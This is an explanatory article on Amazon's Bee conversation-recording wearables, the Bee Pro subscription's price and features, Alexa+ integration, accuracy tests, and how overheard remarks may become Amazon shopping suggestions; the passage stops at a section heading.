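# Amazon's Bee Pro subscription: Alexa+ and shopping suggestions from recorded conversations

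## Bee and the devices Amazon launched in October 2026

Bee is an Amazon company that makes small devices for listening to conversations. Its software turns them into summaries, to-do lists and reminders, which the user reads in an app. It also identifies themes that recur from day to day and recommends personal goals. The app and the service behind the devices are also called Bee.

On 15 October 2026, Amazon (2026) announced two new Bee models and a paid plan, Bee Pro, at $11.99 a month. The Bee Frontier goes on the wrist or clips to clothing, and the Bee Eclipse attaches magnetically to the back of a phone. Bee Pro subscribers can connect Bee to Alexa+, Amazon's AI assistant, and to Amazon.com, where products mentioned in conversation can appear as shopping suggestions.

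The link to Amazon's shop made this more than a routine gadget launch. Rao (2026), in *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option*, pointed out that devices that transcribe meetings were already abundant, and Amazon hoped that ties to Alexa+ and its own marketplace would win people over. Amazon (2026), in its guide to Alexa+, counts more than 300 million items with free shipping for US members of Prime, its paid membership programme. Selling on this scale gives Amazon an obvious interest in hearing what people are about to buy.

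In early coverage on the technology news site GeekWire, *Amazon's new AI devices can listen to conversations*, Bishop (2026) led with the shopping suggestions and the requirement that users subscribe to Bee Pro and opt in to get them. In *Amazon debuts two new AI wearable devices that can listen to conversations*, Dotson (2026) discussed the launch in light of questions that every maker of such wearables faces about the security of personal information and the consent of everyone the device hears.

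### The startup and the Bee Pioneer

Bee's founders incorporated the company in 2022 as Bluush Inc., and it raised roughly $8.5 million in total, according to ETCentric's *Amazon Buying Startup Bee, Maker of the Pioneer AI Bracelet*, which cites Bloomberg. Entrepreneur's *Amazon Is Acquiring Bee, an AI Wearable Startup* reports that the company raised $7 million in 2024 alone and listed two to ten employees on its LinkedIn page.

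Android Authority got an early look at the first device, the Bee Pioneer, at the CES electronics show in January 2025, when it worked only with iPhones. Phones already have microphones, but Bee works best when it listens as much of the time as possible, which would drain a phone or smartwatch battery too quickly. The Pioneer was therefore a separate device that did little except listen. Even then, well before Bee was linked to shopping, its software acted on passing remarks. In Android Authority's example, if someone said they would like to look into an African vacation, Bee would create a task and schedule it.

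Bee sold the Pioneer for $49.99, only in the United States. It had two microphones, one button and a green light that came on while it was capturing speech, and it ran for seven days on a charge. It came with wristbands and a clip. By default, it stopped recording after a period of silence, whose length the owner could set from five minutes to 24 hours.

Reports conflict on whether the Pioneer also carried a monthly fee. Entrepreneur wrote that it required a $19 subscription, while Notebookcheck, covering the same news, wrote that it required none. Before the October 2026 launch, Bee's product page described a premium subscription as still to come. This supports Notebookcheck's account, at least for the later part of the Pioneer's time on sale, and Bee Pro appears to be the promised subscription.

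### Amazon's purchase

Maria de Lourdes Zollo, Bee's co-founder and chief executive, announced the sale to Amazon in a LinkedIn post on 22 July 2025. The companies did not disclose the price, and Amazon offered jobs to all of Bee's employees. Fortune's *Amazon goes shopping for an AI wearable* (2025) grouped Bee with gadget startups Amazon had bought earlier, including the doorbell maker Ring and the home-networking company Eero.

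Some of Bee's privacy plans were unfinished when the deal became public. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the startup intended to record only people who had consented, but the device did not appear to do so at the time. The startup also wanted to let users make certain topics and places off limits, and to process data on the device instead of in the cloud. It was unclear whether Amazon would keep these plans. Amazon responded that it "cares deeply" about privacy and security.

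The deal closed before the end of the year, since Amazon, in a 2026 account of Bee's progress, dates Bee's arrival to "last year". The same account lists what Bee had added since then:

- Actions connects Bee to email and a calendar. When the user mentions needing to write to someone or arrange a meeting, Bee can draft the email or create the invitation.
- Daily Insights looks for patterns across weeks, such as changes in mood or in relationships, and recommends goals.
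- Voice Notes lets the user press the button and dictate a thought.

Another feature, Templates, had not yet been released but was ready by the October launch. It adapts a summary to its setting, turning a lecture into a study plan or a sales call into a list of next steps. Bee's team also called Bee and Alexa "natural complements" in this account, months before the two could be connected, but did not mention shopping.

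### The Frontier and the Eclipse

Low (2026) noted in *Bee unveils two AI note-taking devices* that the new models were Bee's first since Amazon bought the company. The table compares them with the Pioneer. The battery figures come from the manufacturer.

| | Bee Pioneer | Bee Frontier | Bee Eclipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $49.99 | $74.99 | $99.99 |
| Where it goes | Wrist or clip | Wrist or clip | Back of a phone, by magnet |
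| Battery life | 7 days | Up to 7 days | More than 21 days |
| Microphones | Two | Two | Number not given in the announcement |
| Controls | One button | One button | One button |
| Indicator light | Yes, green | Yes | Yes |
| Automatic shut-off | After 5 minutes to 24 hours of silence | After a period of silence that the user sets | Not described separately |
| On sale | Before October 2026 | Since 15 October 2026 | "Available soon", no date |

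On paper, the Frontier is a modest update. It costs $25 more than the Pioneer and has the same battery life and number of microphones. The clearest improvement is in water resistance. Bee warned Pioneer owners not to submerge the device, but the Frontier is rated IP67, so it keeps out dust and can survive brief submersion in shallow water. The band is silicone, and the colours are Lavender, Sage and Onyx. Amazon says noise filtering lets the microphones work in a crowded restaurant or an open office.

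The Frontier has no display and does not track health, according to Rao. It also has no speaker, as Siegler (2026) observed in *Bee Here Now* after buying a $75 Bee on Amazon. Its output therefore appears elsewhere, normally in the Bee app.

The button turns the microphones on and off, and the light shows when they are on. Within a day of the launch, people disagreed about whether anyone but the wearer could tell from such a light what is happening. The user can also set the Frontier to switch itself off after a period without sound, such as five or fifteen minutes. This suits a device forgotten on a bedside table, but it would help much less with one left running in a busy office, where there is always some sound to reset the timer.

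The Eclipse is about the size of a credit card and clips to a phone. It does the same job as the Frontier, also charges by USB-C, and will come in Silver, Midnight, Honey and Blush. Amazon gives the example of a phone call with family or friends to plan a vacation, in which Bee keeps track of arrival times and favourite restaurants. The reason for using a separate microphone instead of the phone's is probably the same as for the Pioneer, since the Eclipse has its own battery and can run for three weeks without draining the phone's.

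Based on public sources, the Eclipse does not appear to be on sale yet. Rao reported on launch day that it would be "available soon", and EconoTimes' *Amazon Sells Bee Frontier for $74.99, Plans Phone-Mounted Eclipse* (2026) reported four days later that Amazon had not announced a sale date. No date has appeared in news coverage since. Bee's home page now invites visitors to choose how Bee fits them, but it does not make clear whether the Eclipse is on sale.

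Siegler's account is one of the few by someone who paid for the device, and it is enthusiastic. He found the summaries "maybe not 100% accurate" but good enough to jog his memory. The week he wrote, a hotel charged him for a drink he said he never ordered, and Bee's summary of his exchange with the bartender matched what he remembered. This is one person's experience over a short period, and he checked the summary only against his memory.

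### What Alexa+ is and who gets it

Alexa is the voice assistant in Amazon's Echo speakers and other devices. Its successor, Alexa+, is built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, using models from Amazon's Nova family and from the AI company Anthropic. The older Alexa mostly handled short, formulaic requests. Alexa+ keeps the context of a conversation, so a user can continue it over several days, and it can handle errands such as ordering takeout, reserving a table, booking a ride or scheduling a home repair. It runs on Alexa devices, in the Alexa app and on Alexa.com. Amazon has also announced integrations with products from other companies, including BMW, Samsung, Bosch and Oura.

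Amazon offers Alexa+ to customers in the United States in three ways:

- Prime members have had it at no extra cost since February 2026. They get unlimited use for the whole household.
- People without Prime can pay $19.99 a month for the same full service.
- Anyone can try a free version by text, in the app or on the website, within limits on use.

Connecting Bee to Alexa+ appeals to owners because Alexa+ can answer aloud and Bee has no speaker. They can then ask Alexa for a meeting summary, or for the name of a book a friend recommended, without taking out their phone. Prime membership includes Alexa+ but not this connection, which requires Bee Pro.

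### Timeline from the purchase to the latest news

- 22 July 2025: Zollo announces that Amazon is buying Bee. The deal closes by the end of the year.
- Early 2026: Bee, now part of Amazon, has added Actions, Daily Insights and Voice Notes.
- February 2026: Alexa+ becomes free for Prime members.
- 15 October 2026: Amazon announces the Frontier, the Eclipse and the connections to Alexa+ and Amazon.com. The Frontier goes on sale the same day.
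- 16 October 2026: Jeff Williams, a former security engineer at Amazon's cloud business, objects that the consent prompt and the indicator light reach the wearer and not the people being recorded. Amazon points to its safeguards, including the automatic shut-off, as Bishop (2026), in *Amazon’s new Bee AI devices have a bystander problem*, reports.
- 19 October 2026: EconoTimes reports that the Eclipse still has no sale date.
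- 20 October 2026: The technology site TechRadar criticises the use of conversations for shopping, in TechRadar's *Amazon wants you to wear an AI that remembers your conversations*.
- 25 October 2026: Siegler publishes his account of using a Bee. He is impressed by how well it works and cannot decide whether every large technology company will copy it or whether a backlash will get it banned.

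## What the Bee Pro subscription costs and includes

Bee Pro costs $11.99 a month or $99.99 a year after a 30-day free trial for new customers, EconoTimes reports. The yearly plan works out to $8.33 a month and is cheaper for anyone who subscribes for at least nine months. Some launch coverage, including *Amazon's New Gadgets Include An AI Assistant That's Always Listening To You* (Shukla, 2026), rounded the monthly fee to $12. Bee's home page lists the plan's connections but not its price.

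The trial comes with either device, according to Tech Stories Online's *Bee Frontier AI Wearable and Bee Eclipse Phone Attachment Listed on Amazon* (2026), which describes the US listings.

### What works without paying

Bee works without a subscription, summarising the buyer's conversations and giving them 14 days of history. The table shows what new buyers get, based on EconoTimes, Shukla, and Bee's and Amazon's descriptions.

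| Feature | Without paying | With Bee Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation summaries | Yes | Yes |
| Conversation storage | 14 days | Unlimited |
| Desktop app | No | Yes |
| Suggested tasks | No | Yes |
| AI models | Standard | Better models |
| Mail | No | Gmail, Microsoft Outlook |
| Calendar | No | Google Calendar, Microsoft Outlook |
| Photos | No | Yes |
| Health data | No | Apple HealthKit |
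| Alexa+ | No | Yes |
| Amazon.com | No | Yes, if the user opts in |

The free version keeps 14 days of history, which would suit someone who mainly wants to check what was agreed at yesterday's meeting. It fits less well with Amazon's advertising that the Frontier becomes more useful over time, because a user cannot look up what a doctor told them months ago. Telecompaper's *Amazon launches new Bee personal AI devices with Pro subscription* lists unlimited storage first among the Pro plan's benefits.

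It is unclear whether Bee deletes non-subscribers' older conversations or only hides them. New owners may have 30 days of conversations by the end of the trial, and they would presumably lose access to more than half of them if they don't subscribe.

Suggested tasks are the other major feature missing without Bee Pro. One of Amazon's examples for the Frontier is making sure the wearer buys the dish soap they said they would. Without the subscription, the soap might still appear in a summary, but Bee would not suggest buying it as a task. Low and Shukla both concluded that buyers need Bee Pro to get the most out of the hardware.

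Voice Notes, Templates and Daily Insights all existed before Bee Pro, and the published lists of free and paid features do not clearly assign them to either plan. A 14-day limit would at least make Daily Insights less useful, since it relies on weeks of conversations.

### The rule for Pioneer owners

Bee states on a help page that people who bought a Pioneer before 15 October 2026 keep their existing features at no charge, and that new features, such as the desktop app, will be part of Bee Pro. Pioneer owners can subscribe to get them.

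Under the rule, someone who bought a Pioneer for $49.99 in September 2026 gets several features free that a Frontier buyer can get only by paying $11.99 a month. When Amazon bought Bee, the Pioneer could use mail, photos, location and calendars without a paid plan, according to Notebookcheck's *Amazon acquires Bee, maker of budget-friendly AI wearable without mandatory subscription*. By early 2026, Amazon had added Actions, which drafts emails and invitations.

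However, Pioneer owners almost certainly need Bee Pro to use the connections to Alexa+ and Amazon.com. Bee's help page does not name these connections, but Amazon introduced both on 15 October, so they count as new features.

Bee ties the free features to buying a Pioneer, and the help page doesn't cover what happens to them if the owner switches to a Frontier. Anyone who relies on the free mail and calendar connections may want to ask Bee before switching. The 14-day limit is also missing from the page. If Pioneer owners had longer storage before October, they should still have it, given the promise that nothing changes.

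### What the first year costs

A year of Bee Pro at $11.99 a month costs $143.88. With the device, the total is $218.87 for a Frontier or $243.87 for an Eclipse. Most new buyers would pay slightly less because the free trial covers the first month. The table gives the main combinations, before tax. The last two rows are for people without Prime who also pay for a full year of Alexa+.

| First-year cost | Frontier | Eclipse |
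|---|---|---|
| Device only | $74.99 | $99.99 |
| Device and yearly Bee Pro | $174.98 | $199.98 |
| Device, free trial and eleven monthly payments | $206.88 | $231.88 |
| Device, yearly Bee Pro and Alexa+ | $414.86 | $439.86 |
| Device, free trial, eleven monthly payments and Alexa+ | $446.76 | $471.76 |

A Frontier owner who pays monthly will have spent more on Bee Pro than on the device by the seventh payment, and an Eclipse owner by the ninth.

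For people without Prime, Alexa+ costs more than Bee Pro itself. It is $19.99 a month, or $239.88 a year, which brings the total for both subscriptions to $31.98 a month. Prime includes Alexa+, so they may want to compare the price of Prime before paying for the assistant separately. They can also skip Alexa+, since the other Bee Pro features do not appear to depend on it.

Amazon also offers a free version of Alexa+, but neither Amazon nor Bee appears to have said whether Bee can connect to it. Amazon does not mention Bee in its guide to the Alexa+ plans. Even if the connection works, it would lose most of its appeal because the free version is text-only, and a person who has to type a question into the Alexa app could just as easily open the Bee app.

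Some buyers may object to another monthly bill, even a small one. Kimberly Hamilton of Rocket Money, an app that tracks subscriptions, told Fortune (2026) that its average user adds two to four subscriptions a year and that a quarter of its users have more than 17. People who install such an app probably have more subscriptions than most, so these figures likely overstate what is typical.

### How rivals charge

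Bee Pro is cheap for this market, though some competitors charge no monthly fee. *Friend's No-Subscription Differentiator*, by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts the fees of Friend's competitors at $20 to $30 a month.

Friend sells its AI companion for a single payment of $99 to $129. A Frontier with a year of Bee Pro costs at least $46 more, and the gap grows by about $100 with each further year on the yearly plan. However, people buy Friend largely for emotional support and companionship, while Bee mainly produces summaries and tasks. Charging only once is also a risk for Friend because, as Sacra's *Friend Absorbs AI Inference Costs* explains, each conversation costs the company money to process, and it earns nothing more from the customer after the sale.

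Sandbar, which makes a ring for recording spoken notes, lets users capture as many notes as they like for free, whereas free Bee users have only two weeks of history. Sandbar charges for unlimited conversation with its AI. Sacra's *Sandbar Pro Attach Rate Determines Viability* argues that conversation is the part of the service that costs most to run and most distinguishes the product. In early testing, 60% of use was back-and-forth conversation.

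The recorder maker UMEVO advertises unlimited use of its Note Plus free for the first year. Recolx, another recorder maker, gives buyers a three-month trial, compared with Bee's 30 days. Like Bee, it reserves its more advanced AI models for paying members.

The closest match to Bee was probably Limitless, which sold a $99 pendant, limited AI use on its free plan and charged $20 a month to remove the limit. The pendant and a year of the paid plan cost $339 in total. Feedbagel's *Bee* notes that Meta bought the company at the end of 2025, so these figures are no longer a guide to current prices.

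TechRadar's *Amazon really wants AI listening wherever you go* compares the new Bee models with the Apple Watch Series 12 and Ultra 4, which have similar features called Siri Recap and Live Rewind. Someone who already wears one of these watches has less reason to buy a Bee and pay a monthly fee for it.

### Why the shopping connection costs money

Subscribers pay for the shopping connection, which can also bring Amazon sales, so it is fair to ask why Amazon charges for it.

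According to EconoTimes, Bee says it charges for the subscription to help pay for the AI services behind the paid features. This is plausible, because a device that listens for much of the day picks up a lot of speech to process. But it doesn't explain as well why Bee charges for some features and not others. Bee summarises conversations for free, which is probably a large part of its computing bill. Yet it charges for long-term storage of transcripts, which should cost much less because text takes up little space.

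Neither Amazon nor Bee appears to have explained why the shopping connection requires Bee Pro. The simplest explanation is that Bee planned a subscription before it had anything to do with Amazon's shop. Amazon may then have added the shopping connection to that plan, alongside mail, calendar and the other features. When Android Authority met Bee's founders in January 2025, they intended to make money from hardware and a subscription, not from users' data. A reader's comment on the blog 248am quotes an earlier Bee FAQ that offered "Bee Premium" at $12 a month. If the quotation is accurate, Amazon launched the plan at almost the same price.

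When Amazon bought Bee, Retail Dive predicted that the startup's plans for a subscription would gain momentum, because Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had long focused on recurring revenue. Amazon's quarterly subscription revenue had just risen 9% to $11.7 billion.

The fee may well be worth more to Amazon than the extra shopping, at least per customer. If Amazon earned, for illustration, ten cents on every additional dollar a subscriber spent, the subscriber would have to spend about $120 more each month to bring in as much as the fee does. Amazon has to pay for AI services out of the fee, but few people are likely to buy that much more because of reminders.

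Amazon charges for the shopping connection, which limits its audience. This counts against the idea that Bee Pro exists chiefly to turn conversations into sales, because Amazon would then have good reason to make the connection free for every Bee owner. However, the free trial gives every new buyer a month to try the connection and get used to it.

The longer-term value could be greater. Sacra's *Amazon's integration threatens Instinct*, which compares Amazon with a startup that makes a personal AI agent, argues that Amazon's advantage is in distribution and payments. A rival may understand what a user wants equally well, but Amazon already runs the shopping cart and the delivery service, so it can turn a remark into a purchase without involving another company. This is an analyst's view, and Amazon has not given it as the reason for Bee Pro.

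Bee Pro costs $11.99 a month, and its shopping suggestions are not sold separately. Someone who subscribes for the unlimited storage can leave the Amazon.com connection off but pays the same price. Amazon collects the fee whether or not the suggestions are useful, and it earns more when the subscriber buys something.

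## How Bee turns conversations into tasks, and what Alexa+ adds

With or without the subscription, Bee's software starts by turning a conversation into text. Suppose that Maya, who pays for Bee Pro and wears a Frontier, has lunch with her colleague Tom. She promises to email him the budget by Thursday, they agree to meet again on Tuesday at ten, and Tom offers to book a restaurant table for fifteen people. If Bee works correctly, it will give Maya one email to send and one meeting to attend, but not the restaurant booking, which Tom offered to make.

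### From speech to a transcript

Maya presses the button, and the indicator light comes on. Amazon says Bee prompts users to get permission from the other people on a call. Apart from that, Maya has nothing to approve until there is something for her to read. The button starts and stops the microphones, and in its user guide, Bee suggests pressing it twice to process an important exchange quickly and bookmark it.

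Bee transcribes conversations as they happen and then deletes the audio. The results appear in an app for iPhones and, in the United States, for phones with Android 13 or newer. Bee advertises that it can understand speech even on a busy construction site, but gives no figures to support this.

Deleting the audio helps privacy, but it makes it harder to check the transcript for errors. If the transcript shows Maya promising the budget by Tuesday, she cannot replay the conversation to check and has to rely on her memory or ask Tom.

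Bee also has to work out who said what, because "I'll book the table" is a task for Maya only if Maya said it. Bee's notes for developers list transcripts with speaker identification first among the service's outputs. Siegler did a brief setup so the app could recognise his voice, although Amazon had claimed earlier in 2026 that Bee needed no setup. He did not enter his relatives' voices, but Bee soon told them apart and worked out their names. Bee does not appear to have explained how. The software may pick up names when people address one another, in which case it could not identify Tom by name from a lunch where nobody said "Tom".

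### From a transcript to a task

Bee's AI then writes a summary. Large language models typically do this kind of work, though neither Amazon nor Bee appears to name the model it uses. Maya can choose a template to suit the occasion.

The software also extracts to-dos, such as emailing Tom the budget, and facts that Bee stores about the user, such as that Maya works with Tom. A mistaken fact could cause trouble for longer than a mistaken to-do, because Bee uses what it has learnt about a person to make later suggestions.

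Users have some control over the facts Bee saves. In early 2025, the Pioneer's app asked its user at eight every evening to confirm or deny what it had overheard and inferred, according to Al-Sibai in *New AI Gadget Records Your Entire Life and Then Lies to You*. VICE reported that users swiped left or right on each fact, as on a dating app. Bee's user guide explains that people can edit or delete facts on the memory screen and correct a summary by pressing on its text, but it does not describe the evening check. The controls in the guide are useful, but only to people who look for mistakes.

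Bee seems to keep suggested to-dos separate from the tasks a user has accepted. Its developer documentation has an entry called "todoSuggestions", and Amazon describes the paid feature as suggested tasks. If the app works this way, Maya would see "Email Tom the budget" as a suggestion and decide whether to keep it. But the entry's name doesn't establish what appears on her screen.

It is also unclear how firm a promise must be before Bee treats it as a task. In Android Authority's early example of the African vacation, a passing wish was enough. A low threshold catches more real commitments but also produces more tasks the user never meant to take on.

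Bee recommends that users say the main points aloud after a conversation, which probably helps with several of these problems. Maya's recap would be uninterrupted and in the one voice the app has learnt, and she could say clearly that she is sending the budget and Tom is booking the table.

### Emails and calendar invitations

If Maya has connected her mail and calendar, Bee's Actions feature can draft the email to Tom and create an invitation for Tuesday at ten. Bee can also pick out important messages in her inbox and suggest how to follow them up.

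Amazon's descriptions differ on whether Bee or the user finishes a task. In early 2026, Amazon wrote that Bee could draft an email, create an invite and "handle it for you". For the October launch, it said only that Bee could draft follow-up emails and create invitations. Bee's home page advertises a way to "automate tasks". Amazon does not specify in any of these descriptions whether Maya has to approve the result.

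Maya can probably review an email before it goes out, because Bee writes it as a draft. It's less clear whether she can review calendar invitations. An entry in her own calendar affects only her, but if Bee sends Tom an invitation without her review, he could receive the wrong time before she notices the mistake. A new owner can safely find out by trying the feature with a friend who knows it's a test.

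### How accurate Bee is

Victoria Song of The Verge ran the best-known early test, wearing a Pioneer for a month in early 2025, before Amazon bought Bee. Al-Sibai and VICE both described her review, so their articles cover the same test.

Song found that Bee could not reliably tell speakers apart. It treated her own words, other people's, television dialogue and a Kendrick Lamar song as equally relevant to her life. When she watched an episode of the sitcom *Abbott Elementary* in which a bus strike kept pupils out of school, Bee stored the strike as a fact about her.

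Bee made a more worrying mistake on a bus ride. It inferred that Song, a journalist in the New York area, had a patient in Louisiana who was going to harm someone, and later suggested that she follow up with the patient. Song spotted the error immediately because it was absurd, but a plausible error, such as a wrong deadline from a real meeting, would be much easier to miss.

Bee could also transcribe speech correctly but pick out the wrong things as important. After Song joked about an upset stomach, Bee suggested Lactaid, a product for people who have trouble digesting dairy. She also noticed that the daily summaries seemed to include parts of conversations that took place while the device was muted.

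She did find the summaries of work meetings convenient. But by the end of the second week she was obsessed with the daily summaries, and she later began questioning "memories" that did not match her own. Someone who buys Bee so that they have less to remember may be disappointed if they have to spend the evening checking its output.

Zollo, Bee's chief executive, told The Verge that the company was developing "liveness detection" to keep the device from mistaking broadcasts for real conversations. It is unclear whether Bee has released the feature. The noise filtering Amazon advertises for the Frontier would not solve the problem by itself, because television dialogue is clear speech.

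Siegler had a much better experience in October 2026. Bee identified his relatives, which suggests progress since Song's test, and he praised its suggested action items. However, Song had used Bee for a month, while the Frontier had been on sale for only ten days when Siegler published his account, which does not mention television. Neither scored Bee's output against a recording, so their accounts cannot show how much its accuracy has improved.

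Bee's summary presumably made Siegler more confident in disputing the charge for the hotel drink, but the hotel had no audio to check it against. He doubted that the summary would count in court and thought people could probably manipulate such records. He also mentions that Bee can make recordings, which conflicts with Amazon's statement that Bee never stores audio, though he may have meant transcripts.

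Bee's home page is more flattering, with a 4.8 rating from the App Store and a series of enthusiastic comments. The company chose the comments, so they don't show how often Bee makes mistakes. All of them are dated before 15 October, when the Frontier went on sale, so they come from people using the older device.

The comments still help show who might benefit most. One is from a person with a hearing impairment, and another is from someone with ADHD who describes being very forgetful. For them, even an imperfect summary may be far better than none. But someone who missed or forgot part of a conversation is also less likely to notice when Bee gets that part wrong.

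Neither Amazon nor Bee appears to have published error rates for transcripts, speaker names or to-dos.

### What the Alexa+ connection does

At the start of 2026, Amazon would not tell GeekWire whether it planned to integrate Bee with Alexa. In October, it launched a connection that gives Bee Pro subscribers another way to access what Bee has already produced. Bee suggests asking "What are my Bee insights from yesterday?" or "What are my Bee to-dos?" Amazon gives similar examples, such as asking for a meeting summary.

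In all these examples, Alexa+ retrieves information. Maya could ask an Echo speaker in her kitchen what she had promised to do, and hear that Tom needs the budget by Thursday. This would be convenient when her hands are full, but she would still have to send the email.

Alexa+ also keeps its own task list. According to Amazon's *Managing Reminders and Tasks with Alexa+*, users add tasks by speaking to Alexa, for example by asking it to add watering the plants. When a reminder is due, Alexa announces it aloud and sends a notification to the user's phone. Amazon does not appear to have documented any way for Bee's to-dos to enter this list automatically. Without one, Maya would have to remember to ask for her Bee to-dos, and her Echo would not remind her on Thursday unless she had asked Alexa to set a reminder.

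### What Alexa+ and Alexa for Shopping can do without Bee

Alexa+ can do much more when someone asks it directly. Besides rides and restaurant tables, it can arrange tickets and other services through accounts with outside companies, according to Amazon's *How Third-Party Services Work with Alexa+*. A week before the Bee launch, Wilmot (2026) reported in *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday* that Alexa+ had added holiday bookings through a collaboration with the travel company eDreams ODIGEO.

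Amazon's instructions include a check before at least some of these bookings. Amazon's *How to Request Home Services with Alexa+* tells the user to confirm or edit a cleaning or repair job before Alexa+ sends the request. For a haircut or massage, Alexa+ lists businesses and asks about availability and other missing details, according to Amazon's *How to Book Local Services with Alexa+*. When a booking goes through an outside company, that company emails a confirmation. The user must contact the company directly for help with the purchase, so a mistaken booking could take some effort to undo.

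Buying from Amazon can take a single sentence. The commands in Amazon's *Shopping with Alexa+* include "Check out my cart" and "Buy [item] now".

Amazon's shop has a closely related assistant, Alexa for Shopping, which merged the earlier assistant Rufus with Alexa+ in May 2026. It is free to all US customers, who need neither Prime nor an Echo. By 29 October 2026, Amazon counted more than 100 everyday actions it could handle, including tracking a refund, skipping a subscription delivery and adding items to a baby registry. It can also carry a purchase forward in several ways:

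- It can fill a cart from past orders, for example with the customer's usual cleaning products. The customer then checks out.
- Scheduled Actions can research products and add them to the cart, once or on a regular schedule. The customer reviews the cart and pays.
- Auto-Buy purchases an item when it reaches a target price, using the customer's default payment method.
- Buy for Me completes a purchase from another retailer's site with the customer's Amazon payment and shipping details, after the customer taps a button.

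Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* also noted that Auto-Buy can complete a purchase automatically, while Scheduled Actions leave time for a review before checkout. Even Auto-Buy needs an earlier instruction. In one of Amazon's examples, a customer asks it to buy a T-shirt when the price is $15 or less. The customer has already chosen the product and a maximum price, and gives up only the chance to reconsider just before the purchase.

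Alexa for Shopping can also use what people have told Alexa elsewhere. In an example from Amazon, a parent uses an Echo to brainstorm ideas for a child's science fair and settles on a homemade volcano. The next day, the parent asks the shopping app for supplies without explaining the project again. This resembles what Bee does with overheard talk, except that the parent was speaking to Alexa on purpose.

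### Whether a Bee to-do can start an action

No source appears to describe a Bee to-do that starts an Alexa+ booking, fills a cart or triggers a purchase. For example, neither Amazon nor Bee has documented that if Maya remarked at lunch that she was out of printer paper, a box would arrive the next day.

Bee's connection to Amazon's shop is separate from its connection to Alexa+ and produces product suggestions. Bishop also reported the two connections separately. Amazon updated its guide to Alexa for Shopping two weeks after the Bee launch. The update included a picture of a chat about the Bee Frontier but did not list Bee among the ways to start a purchase.

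Alexa+ can already act on data from another wearable, the Oura smart ring. According to Amazon's *Manage Your Oura Experience on Alexa+*, Alexa+ can answer questions about the wearer's sleep, much as it answers questions about Bee's summaries. Users can also have the ring's recommended bedtime trigger a routine that adjusts the thermostat, turns off the lights or plays calming music. If Bee could trigger actions in the same way, Amazon would have had good reason to advertise it at the launch.

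So far, Amazon has documented only that Alexa+ can report what Bee took from conversations, not that it can act on them. This doesn't rule out an undocumented or future feature. Bee's team wrote in early 2026 that Bee and Alexa could together deliver "proactive" experiences, which suggests an ambition beyond answering questions.

Maya can turn a Bee to-do into an order herself. She can ask for her to-dos, hear that she needs printer paper, and decide to tell Alexa to buy some. Alexa+ keeps track of context, so Maya might be able to say just "order that", but Amazon does not give this as an example.

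Technically minded owners can also connect Bee to AI assistants such as Claude and Codex, which can then read the owners' conversations, facts, to-dos and daily summaries. *MCP*, a page of Bee's developer documentation, explains how to do this through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving assistants access to outside data. Bee also offers an add-on that sends live updates to an owner's AI agent.

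Both routes are for people willing to use developer tools. The add-on, for example, requires Developer Mode, which users switch on by tapping the app's version number five times. Bee documents these tools as ways to read its data, but an agent that also has access to email or a shopping account could presumably act on what it reads. This setup could automate errands more fully than Amazon's own connection does, and the owner would have to decide which actions need approval.

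### What a misheard promise would cause

Suppose Tom offers at lunch to book a table for fifteen, but Bee mishears him and records that Maya promised to book one for fifty. The table shows the effects of this mistake at increasing levels of automation.

| Level of automation | What the error causes | What could stop it | Documented for Bee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | A wrong sentence in the app | Maya reads and corrects it | Yes |
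| Suggested to-do | A prompt to book for fifty | Maya dismisses it | Yes |
| Draft email | An unsent message to the restaurant | Maya reads it before sending | Yes, but Amazon does not specify who sends it |
| Calendar invitation | Colleagues may receive wrong details | A review, if Bee requires one | Yes, but approval is unclear |
| Alexa+ reads out the to-do | Maya hears the wrong task | She questions it | Yes |
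| Maya asks Alexa+ to book | The restaurant may hold fifty seats | She notices the number when giving the details | No, this is an ordinary Alexa+ request |
| Automatic booking or purchase | A reservation or charge that nobody reviewed | Possibly only a confirmation email afterwards | No |

At the first few levels, Maya loses a few seconds if she notices the mistake. If she corrects the number but overlooks the wrong name, she and Tom may both book a table for fifteen. This is a nuisance, but one phone call would fix it.

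Alexa+ only reads the task aloud, but this still adds a small risk. In the app, Maya can open the summary and see that the restaurant came up in a conversation with Tom. From a speaker, she may hear only that she needs to book a table. If she is cooking, she could easily accept this and ask Alexa to make the reservation.

Bee's error rate matters more when there are fewer checks. As a hypothetical example, if Bee found ten commitments a day and got 5% of them wrong, Maya would have to dismiss three or four bad to-dos a week, which many people would tolerate. If Bee could act on every commitment without asking, the same error rate would cause about fifteen mistaken emails, bookings or purchases a month.

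Approval has limits too, because people tend to check less carefully when a tool is usually right. If Bee becomes more accurate, Maya might miss a larger share of its remaining errors. Approval also doesn't help when Bee misses a promise. If Bee attributes Maya's promise about the budget to Tom, it probably won't suggest a task to her, and she may not notice the mistake until Tom asks where the budget is on Friday.

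Ordinary conversation rarely contains enough detail to place an order. Auto-Buy needs a particular product and a target price. If Maya says she is out of dish soap, she hasn't specified the brand, size or price, or whether she wants to buy it from Amazon. Even a perfect transcript would lack these details, but it could give Amazon enough information to recommend a few products and let her choose.

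## How a spoken remark becomes a product suggestion

According to Amazon, once a Bee Pro subscriber opts in to the Amazon.com connection, items from conversations can appear as recommendations on the Amazon homepage and in Bee's mobile and desktop apps.

Amazon had been tailoring its homepage recommendations for decades before Bee, and it also personalises deals and emails. Its list for Bee doesn't include deals, emails or suggestions that Alexa+ reads aloud.

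A homepage can be less private than an app on someone's phone, because families often share a computer or an Amazon account. If Maya tells Tom she wants to buy her husband a watch, a row of watches on the family laptop could spoil the surprise. Amazon lets people on one account choose separate shopping profiles, but it is unclear whether Bee's suggestions stay within one profile.

### Two descriptions of the same feature

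Amazon writes in its announcement that Bee can "surface items you mention before you forget". The description on Bee's home page is broader, with Bee using "insights from your life" to suggest things the user might need.

Amazon describes suggestions as depending on someone mentioning an item, but Bee's description is broader. Nobody has to name a product, or perhaps even speak, because Bee Pro can also connect to mail, calendars, photos and health data. If Maya books a campsite by email and never talks about the trip, Amazon's description gives her no reason to expect a suggestion, but Bee's would cover one for a tent.

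Other statements make the broader version plausible. In early 2026, Amazon wrote that Bee learns from conversations, emails and other information that users choose to share. According to the October announcement, Bee also draws on connected apps for its insights and recommendations. However, both passages are about Bee in general, not the shopping connection.

The difference may also be due to imprecise wording. Bee's home page gives each connection a single line, and "insights" is Bee's usual word for what it produces. The announcement is more specific, so it is probably the better guide to what the feature does today. But someone who has connected their email or health data can't rule out that the broader description is accurate.

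### From "we're out of dish soap" to a purchase

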